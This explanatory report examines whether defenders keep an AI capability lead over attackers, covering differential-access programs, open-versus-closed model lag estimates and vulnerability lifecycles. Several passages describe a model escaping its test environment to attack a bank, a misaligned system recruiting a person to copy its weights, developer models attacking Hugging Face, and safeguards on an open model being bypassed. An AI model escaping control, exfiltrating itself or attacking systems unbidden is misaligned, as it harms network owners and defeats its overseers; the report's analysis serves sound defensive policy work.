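# The frontier-lead assumption in AI cyber defense, and what is left of it when the attacker is a frontier model

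## What is the frontier-lead assumption?

The frontier-lead assumption is the premise, in debates about AI and computer security, that defenders will use the strongest AI models before attackers can use anything equal. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it. Models at that level can find flaws in software and write programs that exploit them, so they are useful both for repairing flaws and for breaking in. Many arguments that AI will favor defenders therefore depend on defenders getting the new capability early and fixing flaws before attackers can use it to find them.

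That reasoning needs two premises. The defenders-first premise is that defenders get the strongest model before attackers do. The weaker-attacker premise is that whatever attackers use in the meantime is less capable. Different facts support the two premises, and one can fail without the other, though they sound like the same claim because a head start for one side is normally a handicap for the other.

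Developers already act on the defenders-first premise. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of large US technology firms early access to its model Claude Mythos Preview, which has strong hacking skills. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studies the launch as part of a race between defenders and attackers to find the same flaws. Differential access is the policy term for giving defenders a capability earlier, or more fully, than everyone else. OpenAI did something similar in November with GPT-6 Cyber, which it offers only to select customers. Such limits are meant to give security specialists time to find and repair flaws before the capability spreads, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*.

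The weaker-attacker premise depends on how attackers behave. Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on models that run on a developer's servers, because the developer's dedicated teams will monitor and block them. That leaves models anyone can download, which trail the best models by a few months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates the gap at six to seven months on cyber tasks. Saxe thinks attackers could still do harm with a downloaded model, since they can strip out its safety training and train it further for attack. Saxe's argument applies to people who fear getting caught.

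A hypothetical case shows how one premise can hold without the other. A developer finishes a new model and gives a bank and a few dozen other firms access on 1 March. A criminal group that wants to rob the bank uses a downloaded model about as good as the best models of the previous September. Both premises hold. The bank's engineers use the new model to check their payment software, find a flaw that the group's model would have missed, and finish the repair by the end of the month. In a second version, the group gets a login on 8 March from a careless employee at another firm in the program. The bank still had the model a week earlier, but the group now has the same model, and the flaw will stay open for three more weeks.

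Two quantities describe the bank's position. The lag, L, is how many months the attacker's model is behind the best released model, including models released only to selected customers. It is about six months at the start of the story and zero after 8 March, when the two sides reach parity, meaning they use equally capable models. The adoption delay, d, is how many months a given defender takes to start using a model effectively after its release. The bank's delay is about one month, which is short enough to keep it ahead of the attacker when the lag is six months but not when the lag is zero.

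The example uses a bank, which makes defenders look better equipped than many are. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of export controls on frontier AI, notes that the defensive benefit goes to those who can "access, afford and operate" the most capable systems. Poorly funded organizations with old equipment face stronger attackers but cannot adopt the new defenses. For a small hospital outside the program, the defenders-first premise may be false from the start.

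### From a flaw in the code to an installed patch

A software vulnerability is a weakness in a program that someone can use to compromise a computer system. The value of a lead depends on which stage of a vulnerability's lifecycle it speeds up.

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, use a 2015 framework that names nine dates in the life of a software flaw. A programmer introduces the flaw, usually without noticing. Someone discovers it and informs the vendor, which acknowledges the report and later produces a solution, normally a patch (a corrected piece of the program). Someone also discloses the flaw publicly. Sometimes a third party offers its own remedy, and sometimes somebody publishes an exploit, a program or procedure that makes use of the flaw. The ninth date is when an organization installs the fix. Each organization has its own installation date, and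 none of these dates is public.

The order can vary. *How Open Should Open Source Be?* (2011) describes the process in the Firefox browser project. A researcher files a report that only a trusted group can read. A developer writes the patch, others review it, and it goes into the project's public code. The project then merges the patch into its release versions, ships the update and announces the vulnerability. Until the update ships, anyone can read the corrected code while users are still running the faulty version.

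"Exploitation" has two easily confused meanings. *Direction for Detection* (2024), a survey of automated methods for finding vulnerabilities, uses it to mean building a reproducible exploit to confirm that a suspected flaw is real, which defenders routinely do. Incident reports use it to mean attacking someone's live system through the flaw. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy distinguish the two and never count a published demonstration as an attack.

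A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. If an attacker finds one first, the attack can run for a long time. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite an earlier study by Bilge and Dumitraş of 18 vulnerabilities that attackers used before disclosure, for 312 days on average. The same study found that the volume of attacks rose for a while after disclosure, by as much as five orders of magnitude. A lead in finding flaws is most obviously valuable for zero-days, since a defender who finds one first can have a patch ready before attacks increase.

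*Cyber Autonomy* (2020) divides the response to a flaw into three intervals: from the start of discovery to the first announcement, developing a patch, and patching the systems already in use. A stronger model plainly helps with discovery and with writing the patch, but installation depends much more on the organization that runs the software. In October 2026 security firms, with help from AI, found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. After the disclosure on 21 October, the web security firm Cloudflare saw hacking attempts climb into the millions, according to The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*. Nobody has established whether the attackers used AI. They may not have needed it, because they don't have to discover a flaw that is already public. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense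 Balance*, argues more generally that a model which is better in every way may bring no benefit if an inferior one can already do the task. Both premises can therefore be true while a website remains vulnerable because its owner has not installed the patch.

### Who can use a model, and which safeguards apply

Attackers' access depends on how a developer makes a model available, and the three main arrangements differ a good deal.

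Users reach a hosted model only through its developer's servers, where the developer can monitor use and refuse requests. The model's safeguards are trained refusals, classifiers (programs that flag suspicious requests) and account checks, which can reduce the capability a user gets. Anthropic reports that its Fable 5 model performs much like the older Opus 4.8 on cyber tests, because the system falls back to Opus 4.8 when its classifiers detect cyber work. Such filters also block defenders. Engineers at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, told Swissinfo for *Switzerland's open AI model could help guard the web* that hosted frontier models blocked their requests while they were investigating an intrusion. A provider's control is also incomplete. Lohn observes that the number of users and requests may make screening impractical, and that a customer turned away by one provider can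 look for a less scrupulous one.

An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, anyone can download, run and modify. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that users can remove such a model's safeguards much more easily, the developer can hardly monitor its use, and nobody can recall the weights once they are public. A developer that discovers a problem can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone adopt it. Discussions of whether to release such models often rely on marginal risk, the harm a decision adds compared with what would happen without it. If attackers already have something equally good, one more release adds little risk.

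An internal-only model is one that its developer trains, tests or uses but has not released. The public sees least of these models, which include some of the strongest. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) describes the usual sequence, in which a company first uses its most advanced model in-house for weeks or months. Anthropic used an early version of Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. OpenAI kept GPT-4 internal for roughly six months. Some models are never released. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (Axios, August 2026) reports on "Model 2", which Anthropic does not plan to release. Anthropic uses it heavily for its own coding and other work, and describes it as a noticeable improvement on many internal tasks.

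Internal use can also mean weaker safeguards. Delaney and colleagues write that staff may work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the public product's safety filters. In a 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked developers which protections they require for broad internal use, with options including misuse filters, time-limited access to helpful-only versions and keeping logs for at least 30 days. A company may require all of these or none. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to describe how they manage the risks of internal use and to follow their own plan, but Delaney and colleagues note that it sets no minimum standard for the plan.

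### The offense-defense balance

The offense-defense balance is how much a successful attack costs compared with the cost of preventing it. Robert Jervis proposed the idea in 1978 to judge how likely states are to go to war. When attacking is cheap and defending is expensive, every state has more reason to attack. The traditional rule of thumb for land war is that an invader needs three times the defender's force. In computer security, many people believe the attacker has the advantage, though Lohn reviewed the literature and found no consensus.

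Lohn also finds that writers use the phrase to mean quite different things, including the amount of damage, the power to coerce a rival and the inconvenience of staying safe, such as having to remember thirty passwords. Cost is the most convenient of these meanings, but estimates of what an offensive operation costs vary by six orders of magnitude, so we shouldn't expect a precise measurement. Lohn advises worrying less about where the balance stands and asking which way a new technology moves it.

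Having more capable models than attackers is one thing that could shift the balance between attack and defense in defenders' favor. Even with equally capable models, the two sides may not face equally hard tasks. An attacker may need only one way in, while the defender has to keep every system up to date. But the defender built the network and can see what happens on it.

### A person with a model, or a model alone

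"The attacker is a frontier model" can describe two situations. In one, a person chooses a target and uses the model to attack it. In the other, the model is an autonomous attacker, meaning that it attacks a target that no person told it to attack. In both situations, the attacker is at the frontier if the model is at least as strong as the best one defenders can use.

Whether an attack is operated or autonomous doesn't depend on how much of the work the model does. Bengio and colleagues mention a case that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025, in which the attackers automated 80 to 90 percent of an intrusion and stepped in only at critical decisions. That was still an operated attack, because people picked the victim. In a recent test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack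 AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models received only an objective. This was also an operated attack, because people set that objective, even though nobody steered the models afterward. If one of them had left the simulation on its own initiative and broken into a real company, it would have become an autonomous attacker, even though its task was hacking.

*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, presents the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in autumn 2025 and the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models as successive steps in a single shift toward autonomy. That is a reasonable description of how little the humans did, but it obscures the difference in who chose the target.

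*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) draws a related distinction between misuse, where "the user is an adversary", and misalignment, where "the AI is an adversary" and knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. It puts mistakes, where the system does not know that its actions will do harm, in a separate category. An autonomous attacker could belong under misalignment or mistakes. For example, a model that attacks a real network because it believes the network is part of its exercise is making a mistake. The intrusion looks much the same to the network's owner in either case. Misuse and misalignment can also combine, as in the paper's example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it copy its own weights outside the developer's control.

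The autonomous attacker is the main case because it is the harder one for the frontier-lead assumption. A model can attack before its release, when no outside defender has it. Suppose that in mid-February, while the developer is still testing the new model, the model leaves its test environment and breaks into the bank from the earlier example. The bank will be among the first outsiders to get the model, on 1 March, ahead of every criminal group. This keeps the promise behind differential access, but the help arrives two weeks after the break-in. In the notation above, L is negative because the attacker's model is ahead of any released model.

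An operated attack can also happen before release, if an employee uses an internal model for crime. Delaney and colleagues treat that insider threat separately from autonomous misbehavior. But it requires a malicious person with access, and a company can vet its staff and limit who may use the model. Most of the reasons for expecting weaker attackers also assume that the attacker is a person. Saxe's attackers avoid hosted models because they do not want a provider to catch them. Account checks are meant to stop customers, so they do not apply to a model under test. Developers may also have turned off the other safeguards to see what the model can do, as in the AI Security Institute's test. The defense does have an advantage with an internal model, which normally runs on machines that its developer controls. Once the developer notices a problem, it can shut the model down, whereas nobody can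 shut down every copy of an open-weight model.

Only some conclusions about defense depend on the lead. One way to identify them is to suppose that the attacker has a model as good as the defenders', or slightly better. It would then no longer follow that defenders will find the flaws first because their model is stronger. A company could still watch its own network and check its software before using it, since neither requires a better model than the attacker's, but evidence is needed to show how much this helps against a very capable attacker.

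## Who argues that defenders will have the better models, and how does the argument run?

NCC Group, a British security consultancy, says defenders "have access to better AI" because they can easily use the most capable models, while attackers must take care not to expose themselves. Few people state the frontier-lead assumption so plainly as a fact, and AI developers and their allies more often treat it as a goal. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a US congressional subcommittee that making sure defenders can use advanced capabilities first is one of the most effective responses to AI-assisted attacks. He directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

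The argument for how to reach that goal has four steps:

1. A new model finds serious software flaws at a scale that people and earlier models could not match.
2. Its developer gives it to trusted defenders first. This is the defenders-first premise.
3. The defenders use it to find and fix the important flaws.
4. By the time attackers have an equally capable model, those flaws are gone. The weaker-attacker premise enters here, since attackers must be without such a model while the repairs are under way.

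Step 4 is a claim about timing. Let r be the number of months between a defender's first effective use of the model and the day everyone who runs the software has installed the fix. The flaw is gone in time only if d + r < L. For the bank in the earlier example, with a lag of six months and a delay of one, r must be less than five months.

The step also requires the attackers' model to find mostly the same flaws the defenders have already found. Two equally capable models could find different flaws, and then attackers would still have some to exploit after the defenders had fixed all the flaws they knew about.

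### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's announcement of 7 April, *Project Glasswing* (2026), contains nearly the whole argument. In support of step 1, Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in a line of code in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the flaw. Anthropic did not plan to release the model generally. It expected similar capabilities to spread before long, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely.

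The eleven launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, and a public report within 90 days. Step 3 depends heavily on the choice of partners, because when Microsoft or the maintainers of Linux fix a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, including organizations that will never have the model.

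Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that the project was adding about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries, in industries that included power, water and healthcare. It estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also estimated that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, a lag of roughly 8 to 14 months from the April announcement, and might release them without safeguards. By June, partners were finding flaws faster than anyone could check, disclose and patch them, so r had become the main worry.

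On 6 October Anthropic announced that Glasswing's members would move into an expanded verification program with three tiers of access. Every tier includes Anthropic's most capable models and the new ones that follow. Access to future models matters because the head start from any single model runs out. Members could, in principle, keep renewing their head start if they get each new model before attackers have an equivalent.

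### OpenAI's programs

OpenAI began its program two months before Glasswing and has admitted many more people. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published in February, predicted that many models with cyber skills, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available. OpenAI therefore wanted to give its best models to "defenders first", using identity checks to decide who counts as a defender. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), published a week after the Glasswing launch, widened the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The highest tiers got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model that refuses fewer security requests.

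Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. OpenAI wrote that it is not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". That comes close to criticizing Glasswing, where Anthropic picked the partners.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two access tiers in August. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general models without the filters that normally screen security requests. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber. On OpenAI's own set of advanced requests, GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with 95 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, complied with 2 percent under Blue access and 1.5 percent with the public safeguards on. Blue access makes almost no difference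 to these requests because the model is still trained to refuse them, even without the filters.

OpenAI has also tried to reach defenders who could not pay. Its *Daybreak* page offers $1 billion in subsidized access over six months to local governments, critical infrastructure operators, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers.

However, none of these defenders had the strongest existing model. Days before the August announcement, OpenAI had delayed Astra's release because of the hacking ability it showed in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Approved defenders got the best model OpenAI was willing to give them, which satisfies the defenders-first premise if every attacker also has to wait for a release.

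### How strict should differential access be?

Policy researchers who favor differential access distinguish three versions of it. Under "promote access", a developer makes a capability widely available and encourages defenders to adopt it, for example with subsidies. This suits capabilities that could do little harm. "Manage access" means vetting users and giving different groups different levels of capability. "Deny by default" limits the most dangerous capabilities to a few defenders, in the extreme case to the developer and governments. Glasswing began close to "deny by default", while Daybreak manages access and to some extent promotes it.

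Besides the strength of the model, developers are supposed to consider how well a defender can use the capability, how well it can keep it secure, and how many others depend on that defender. A company that makes operating systems scores highly on all three. A rural water utility may be critical to the people it serves but have nobody who can run the model, so the proposal is to help it through a security firm that can.

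The case for giving defenders special access, rather than blocking dangerous uses for everyone, is that blocking does not stop the attackers who matter most. They can use open-weight models, steal a restricted model, or build their own if they work for a capable state. Defenders who obey the rules would then be the only ones without the capability.

This reasoning already weakens the premise that attackers will have worse models. If a thief or a hostile state has the restricted model, a strict program leaves most of the world's defenders worse prepared than a loose one would. Strictness makes it harder for attackers to catch up with the chosen defenders, but it also means fewer defenders have any lead. The chosen defenders also become attractive targets, since a break-in at one of them could give an attacker access to the model.

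### A head start and a durable advantage

The people who promote these programs tend to make two claims at once. The first is that defenders have a temporary head start, which the four steps rely on. The second is that AI will give defenders a lasting advantage by making defense easier relative to attack. Flaws would take less work to fix, new programs would contain fewer of them, and formal verification would become practical. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires, and it has mostly been too laborious for ordinary software.

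Suppose the bank and the criminal group get the same new model on the same day, so the bank has no head start. If the bank has already used AI to rewrite its payment software so that a whole class of flaw cannot occur, the criminals won't find that kind of flaw however good their model is. So the bank can have a durable advantage even when both sides have the same model. It may still need a head start during the transition, because it runs its old software until the rewrite is finished. This is probably why the two claims so often appear together.

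Anthropic makes both arguments, for a temporary lead and for a lasting advantage. It offers partners a "head start" on its *Claude Project Glasswing* page, refers to a "durable advantage" in the April announcement, and ends the June expansion announcement by hoping for a permanent one. Some of the work it describes in June could keep helping defenders after the lead is gone, such as checking code before release and rewriting old programs in memory-safe languages, which rule out a common group of errors. Anthropic says little about why this work should help defenders more than an equally good model helps attackers.

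In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman says defenders have a head start, but he thinks it is shrinking because open-weight models are only a few months behind. He also argues that AI may change the economics of security in defenders' favor. OpenAI is starting to train models to write code more secure than any human could, and he expects their skill at mathematical proof to make formal verification possible where people have found it intractable.

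Brockman's best evidence that problems can be fixed with little effort is a small test on his personal website. He asked the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol to check the site, and it found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them in an hour. Any attacker could have used the same model, so he benefited without having a lead. That benefit depended on the site being simple and having one owner, who could approve every change on the spot. Brockman says many of the 13 problems were probably not exploitable on their own. A hospital with hundreds of connected systems would have more trouble fixing problems than finding them.

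Richard Horne, who heads the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), relies less on the lead. Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats* summarizes an article in which he says that the long-run effect could be positive if technology suppliers use AI to fix weaknesses throughout the life of their products, though he expects immediate risks before then. TechRadar's *Mythos and friends could be a net positive for UK cyber security* reports that he told the NCSC's conference in April that tools like Mythos Preview can be a net benefit to defense with proper guardrails. His version of the durable claim is therefore conditional on what suppliers do with AI and how well developers guard it.

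The NCSC and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) are more confident about the present in a joint article. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces the article as advice on how organizations can "retain a defender advantage" as AI improves, which assumes that they already have one. The advice is to harden systems, detect threats better and automate the response, and much of that would still be useful if attackers and defenders were evenly matched.

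The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe the opposite sequence, in which attackers have the advantage in the near term and defense may scale better later. If the Academies are right, defenders could gain a lasting advantage without ever having had the head start. But defenders would first have to get through a period when attackers are ahead, which the access programs are meant to prevent.

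Other statements concern only the head start. In June the heads of the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies, from the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, told executives to act within months, not years. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* explains the urgency by saying that change must come before attackers worldwide have advanced AI capabilities. OpenAI's August announcement relies on a similar deadline.

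### Who is the attacker supposed to be?

In all of these arguments, the attacker does not yet have the best model and is usually a person or a state. NCC Group describes an attacker who worries about exposure. Anthropic names China, Iran, North Korea and Russia in April, and in June it worries about people using models that other companies release without safeguards. Mythos Preview itself appears as a tool for defenders that would be dangerous if attackers had it.

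Meserole's longer list covers state-linked groups, low-skilled criminals, and anyone who uses a model made by unauthorized distillation. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which can transfer the stronger model's abilities without its safeguards. Attackers can use it to shorten the lag, but they still start from a model that somebody else made available.

Horne's concern is similar. IT Security Guru (2026) reports that he wrote in a letter to the Financial Times that advanced AI is likely to lower the barrier for less-skilled attackers. Clarke, in *Top cybersecurity chief warns of AI dangers*, quotes him as saying that the new models are "not finding new attacks" and only expose more vulnerabilities. His advice to patch promptly and reduce unnecessary exposure makes sense against attackers who exploit ordinary weaknesses more quickly. Defenders can follow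 it without having a better model, though faster attackers leave them less time to do so.

Brockman wrote after OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. He treats the incident as a preview of what a "typical threat actor" will be able to do in the coming months. On that view, defenders still have a head start, because they can prepare until criminals catch up. But Hugging Face had no head start, because the models that broke into it were OpenAI's own. Brockman says that OpenAI underestimated its models and is strengthening its safety requirements, but his ten recommendations for other companies are about getting AI to their security teams quickly.

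OpenAI's August announcement comes closest to treating the developer's own model as a possible attacker. It warns that models with reduced safeguards carry risks "whether from misuse or misalignment", and tells customers to isolate them, monitor them and specify which systems they may access. These precautions cover models that defenders are running, but customers can do nothing to contain an unreleased model inside OpenAI.

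### Early doubts

Within a week of the launch, the security technologist Bruce Schneier dismissed it as "very much a PR play" in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*. He accepted that the new models were better at turning flaws into attacks, but argued that the problem went well beyond Mythos, since Aisle, a security company, had replicated Anthropic's discoveries with older, cheaper models that anyone could use. If so, attackers did not need a model equal to Mythos to find these flaws, which casts doubt on step 4.

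Aisle knew there was something to find, which made its search easier than a real attacker's would be. Schneier also saw some reason for optimism in the result. Defenders only need to find a flaw in order to fix it, while an attacker must also build a working attack, which is harder for an AI than finding the flaw. That would help defenders even if both sides used the same model, but he expects the advantage to shrink as more powerful models reach the public.

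Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD, drew a blunter conclusion from similar evidence about open-weight models. It said the assumption that hostile actors will trail the frontier by many months "is no longer safe", according to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*. Even *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank that wants the US to use AI for defense, reports that most assessments expect China to match the new models in slightly less than a year, if it hasn't already.

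The developers' partial answer is that they never claimed the lead would last. Anthropic's forecast of 6 to 12 months is consistent with the CSIS estimate, at least if China does not already have such a model. A short lead is a reason to hurry, which supports OpenAI's case for admitting thousands of defenders. This doesn't do much to answer Schneier, because hurrying doesn't help if attackers can already find the same flaws. In that case, defenders have to rely on the extra work needed to build an attack, or on partners fixing flaws before an attacker happens to look in the same place.

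*Tipping the Scales* (2025), from CNAS, another Washington think tank, challenges the idea that defenders' advantage will last. Published seven months before Glasswing, it gives three reasons why AI might come to favor attackers. One is that the most capable AI increasingly needs a lot of computation, so defenders may be unable to afford to run it on everything they must protect, while attackers can choose their targets. If a thorough check costs $10,000 per system, a company with 100 systems needs $1 million, while an attacker can examine five of them for $50,000. Defenders have this disadvantage even when both sides have the same model.

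Subsidies reduce the problem for the defenders who get them while the money lasts. Fixing shared software is probably the better reply, because one check of Linux can protect millions of machines. It does less for a company whose weak point is an old password or its own badly configured server.

CNAS also expects AI to carry out attacks from start to finish at machine speed, which would leave people little time to respond. Brockman proposes making the defense faster too. He writes that AI already does the first review of almost all security alerts at OpenAI, and that the company is connecting some alerts to automatic responses with limited powers.

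CNAS's remaining worry is that unreliable AI can hurt defenders more than attackers. An attacker who does not mind collateral damage can let a model make mistakes and try again, but a hospital may harm patients if its automated defense wrongly shuts down its network. Brockman accepts this constraint in practice by keeping people in charge of the highest-impact decisions. That is sensible, but the defender will sometimes be waiting for a person when the attacker is not.

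Before these programs began, the prevailing view among AI and security experts surveyed for *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) was that AI would continue to help attackers more than defenders, though by a narrowing margin. According to Futurescot, the NCSC has since warned that frontier AI could shift the balance in favor of attackers, and it proposes using AI on a national scale to find and respond to threats.

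## How large is the defenders' lead, and what is it worth?

Outsiders rarely know which model a criminal group uses, so as a proxy researchers measure how long the best open-weight models take to match the best closed ones, whose developers do not release the weights. This estimates the lag, L, for an attacker who relies on downloaded models. It does not apply to an attacker that has stolen a closed model or is itself a closed model.

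### How far behind are downloadable models?

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, was the institute's first public comparison of this kind. AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and looked for the earlier closed models they most resembled.

It began with 70 short tasks, each of which tests a specific skill such as finding a flaw in a program. Someone like a data analyst could do the easiest 18, while the hardest eight normally take a specialist with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

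The open models did worse on a longer test. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier even when it was released.

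AISI puts the overall gap at 4 to 7 months. GLM-5.2 fits that range well, but V4-Pro was more than seven months behind on the simulated network. AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had found a gap of 6 to 10 months, so the gap seems to have narrowed.

AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence, because it has only a few such networks. A stalled run also doesn't show whether the model lacked hacking skill or couldn't keep a long plan going. Nobody was defending the networks. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so a determined attacker might do slightly better with them.

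The most important caveat to the July comparison is that it could not show how long open-weight developers would take to make the jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026. Both open models matched closed models from before that month, when Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July. The institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it for *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. The testers also used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and scores how close the model gets to a working attack. K3 never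 achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, whereas the best US models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

But K3 did complete The Last Ones in one of its ten runs. Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete it, in April, so open models were about three months behind in first managing the whole attack. K3 had still not caught up in reliability, since the best closed models succeeded in six or seven runs out of ten. One success might be enough for an attacker who can try ten times, though the owner of a real network might notice the failed attempts.

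Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It held the weights back for two weeks of safety work and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). This was a very short period of differential access. After Anthropic's researchers tested the model, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026).

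The weights became public a little under five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic had forecast that other companies would need 6 to 12 months to catch up, but Z.ai did so in less than three.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for restricting models like this one, so its finding should be checked against independent sources. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading US systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Barry's less alarming estimate for the same model, six to seven months, comes from an index of cyber tests kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

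GLM-5.3 was close to Mythos Preview, but by autumn it was some way behind the frontier. The Straits Times reports that in tests by Irregular, a security research firm, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate, slightly different assessment.

Epoch AI finds that open models have trailed closed ones in general capability by four months on average since January 2026. An earlier Epoch estimate was three months, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave four to eight, using third-party data. It isn't clear whether open models are closer to the frontier in hacking than in other skills. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a model from February on cyber tasks but only one from December overall. Epoch's figures for GLM-5.3 suggest that it is further behind in hacking than overall. The two organizations use different tests,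 which may fully explain the disagreement.

According to Help Net Security, the NCSC in December cited AISI's figure of four to six months for the lag and expected open models to have hacking skills like Astra's during 2027. Four to seven months is therefore a reasonable range for L when the attacker uses a downloaded model.

### What a lead in months means for capability

A lead of four months is worth more when models are improving quickly. Suppose capability doubles every T months. A defender who takes d months to adopt new models is working with the frontier of d months ago, and the attacker is working with the frontier of L months ago. The defender's capability divided by the attacker's is then

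2^((L − d)/T)

A result above 1 means that the defender has the better model in practice.

In February 2026, AISI estimated a T of 4.7 months for cyber tasks. Capability here means the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need for them. Later models have exceeded that trend, so the true doubling time may be shorter. With T at 4.7 months, the ratios are:

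| Attacker's model | Defender adopts at once (d = 0) | Defender takes six months (d = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months behind the best released model | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| 4 months behind | 1.8 | 0.74 |
| Equal to it | 1.0 | 0.41 |
| 3 months ahead of it | 0.64 | 0.27 |

The bank in the earlier example had a delay of one month and faced a criminal group six months behind, so its ratio was 2.1. After the group got a login for the new model, the ratio fell to 0.86.

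Which side is ahead depends only on whether L is larger than d. Faster progress, meaning a shorter doubling time T, increases that side's advantage. If T were three months, the ratio would rise from 1.8 to 2.5 for a defender with no delay facing an attacker four months behind, and fall from 0.41 to 0.25 for a defender with a six-month delay facing an equal model.

Progress may well be getting faster. AISI spent five months designing and building Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes the institute as seeing "no evidence" that the acceleration in cyber capabilities will slow down.

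The formula is only a rough guide, because a model that can complete longer tasks does not necessarily succeed in more attacks. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models solved the Zero Energy network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. A modest difference in capability determined the outcome there, but even a large one would hardly matter against a server with a default password, because the weakest of these models could get in.

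Safeguards also change how much capability each side can use. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the US models' system-level safeguards before comparing them with Kimi K3, but a company without special access gets the public versions, which may refuse security work. Attackers can get past GLM-5.3's safeguards much more easily. Fasano and colleagues did so in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests, using simple methods that failed against Anthropic's protected models. For a defender who has only the public versions, the lead may be shorter than the measured one, or may not exist.

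Attackers, like defenders, need time to adopt a new model. The formula omits the attackers' delay, so it understates the defenders' lead. A criminal group that takes two months to start using a model that is four months behind is effectively six months behind.

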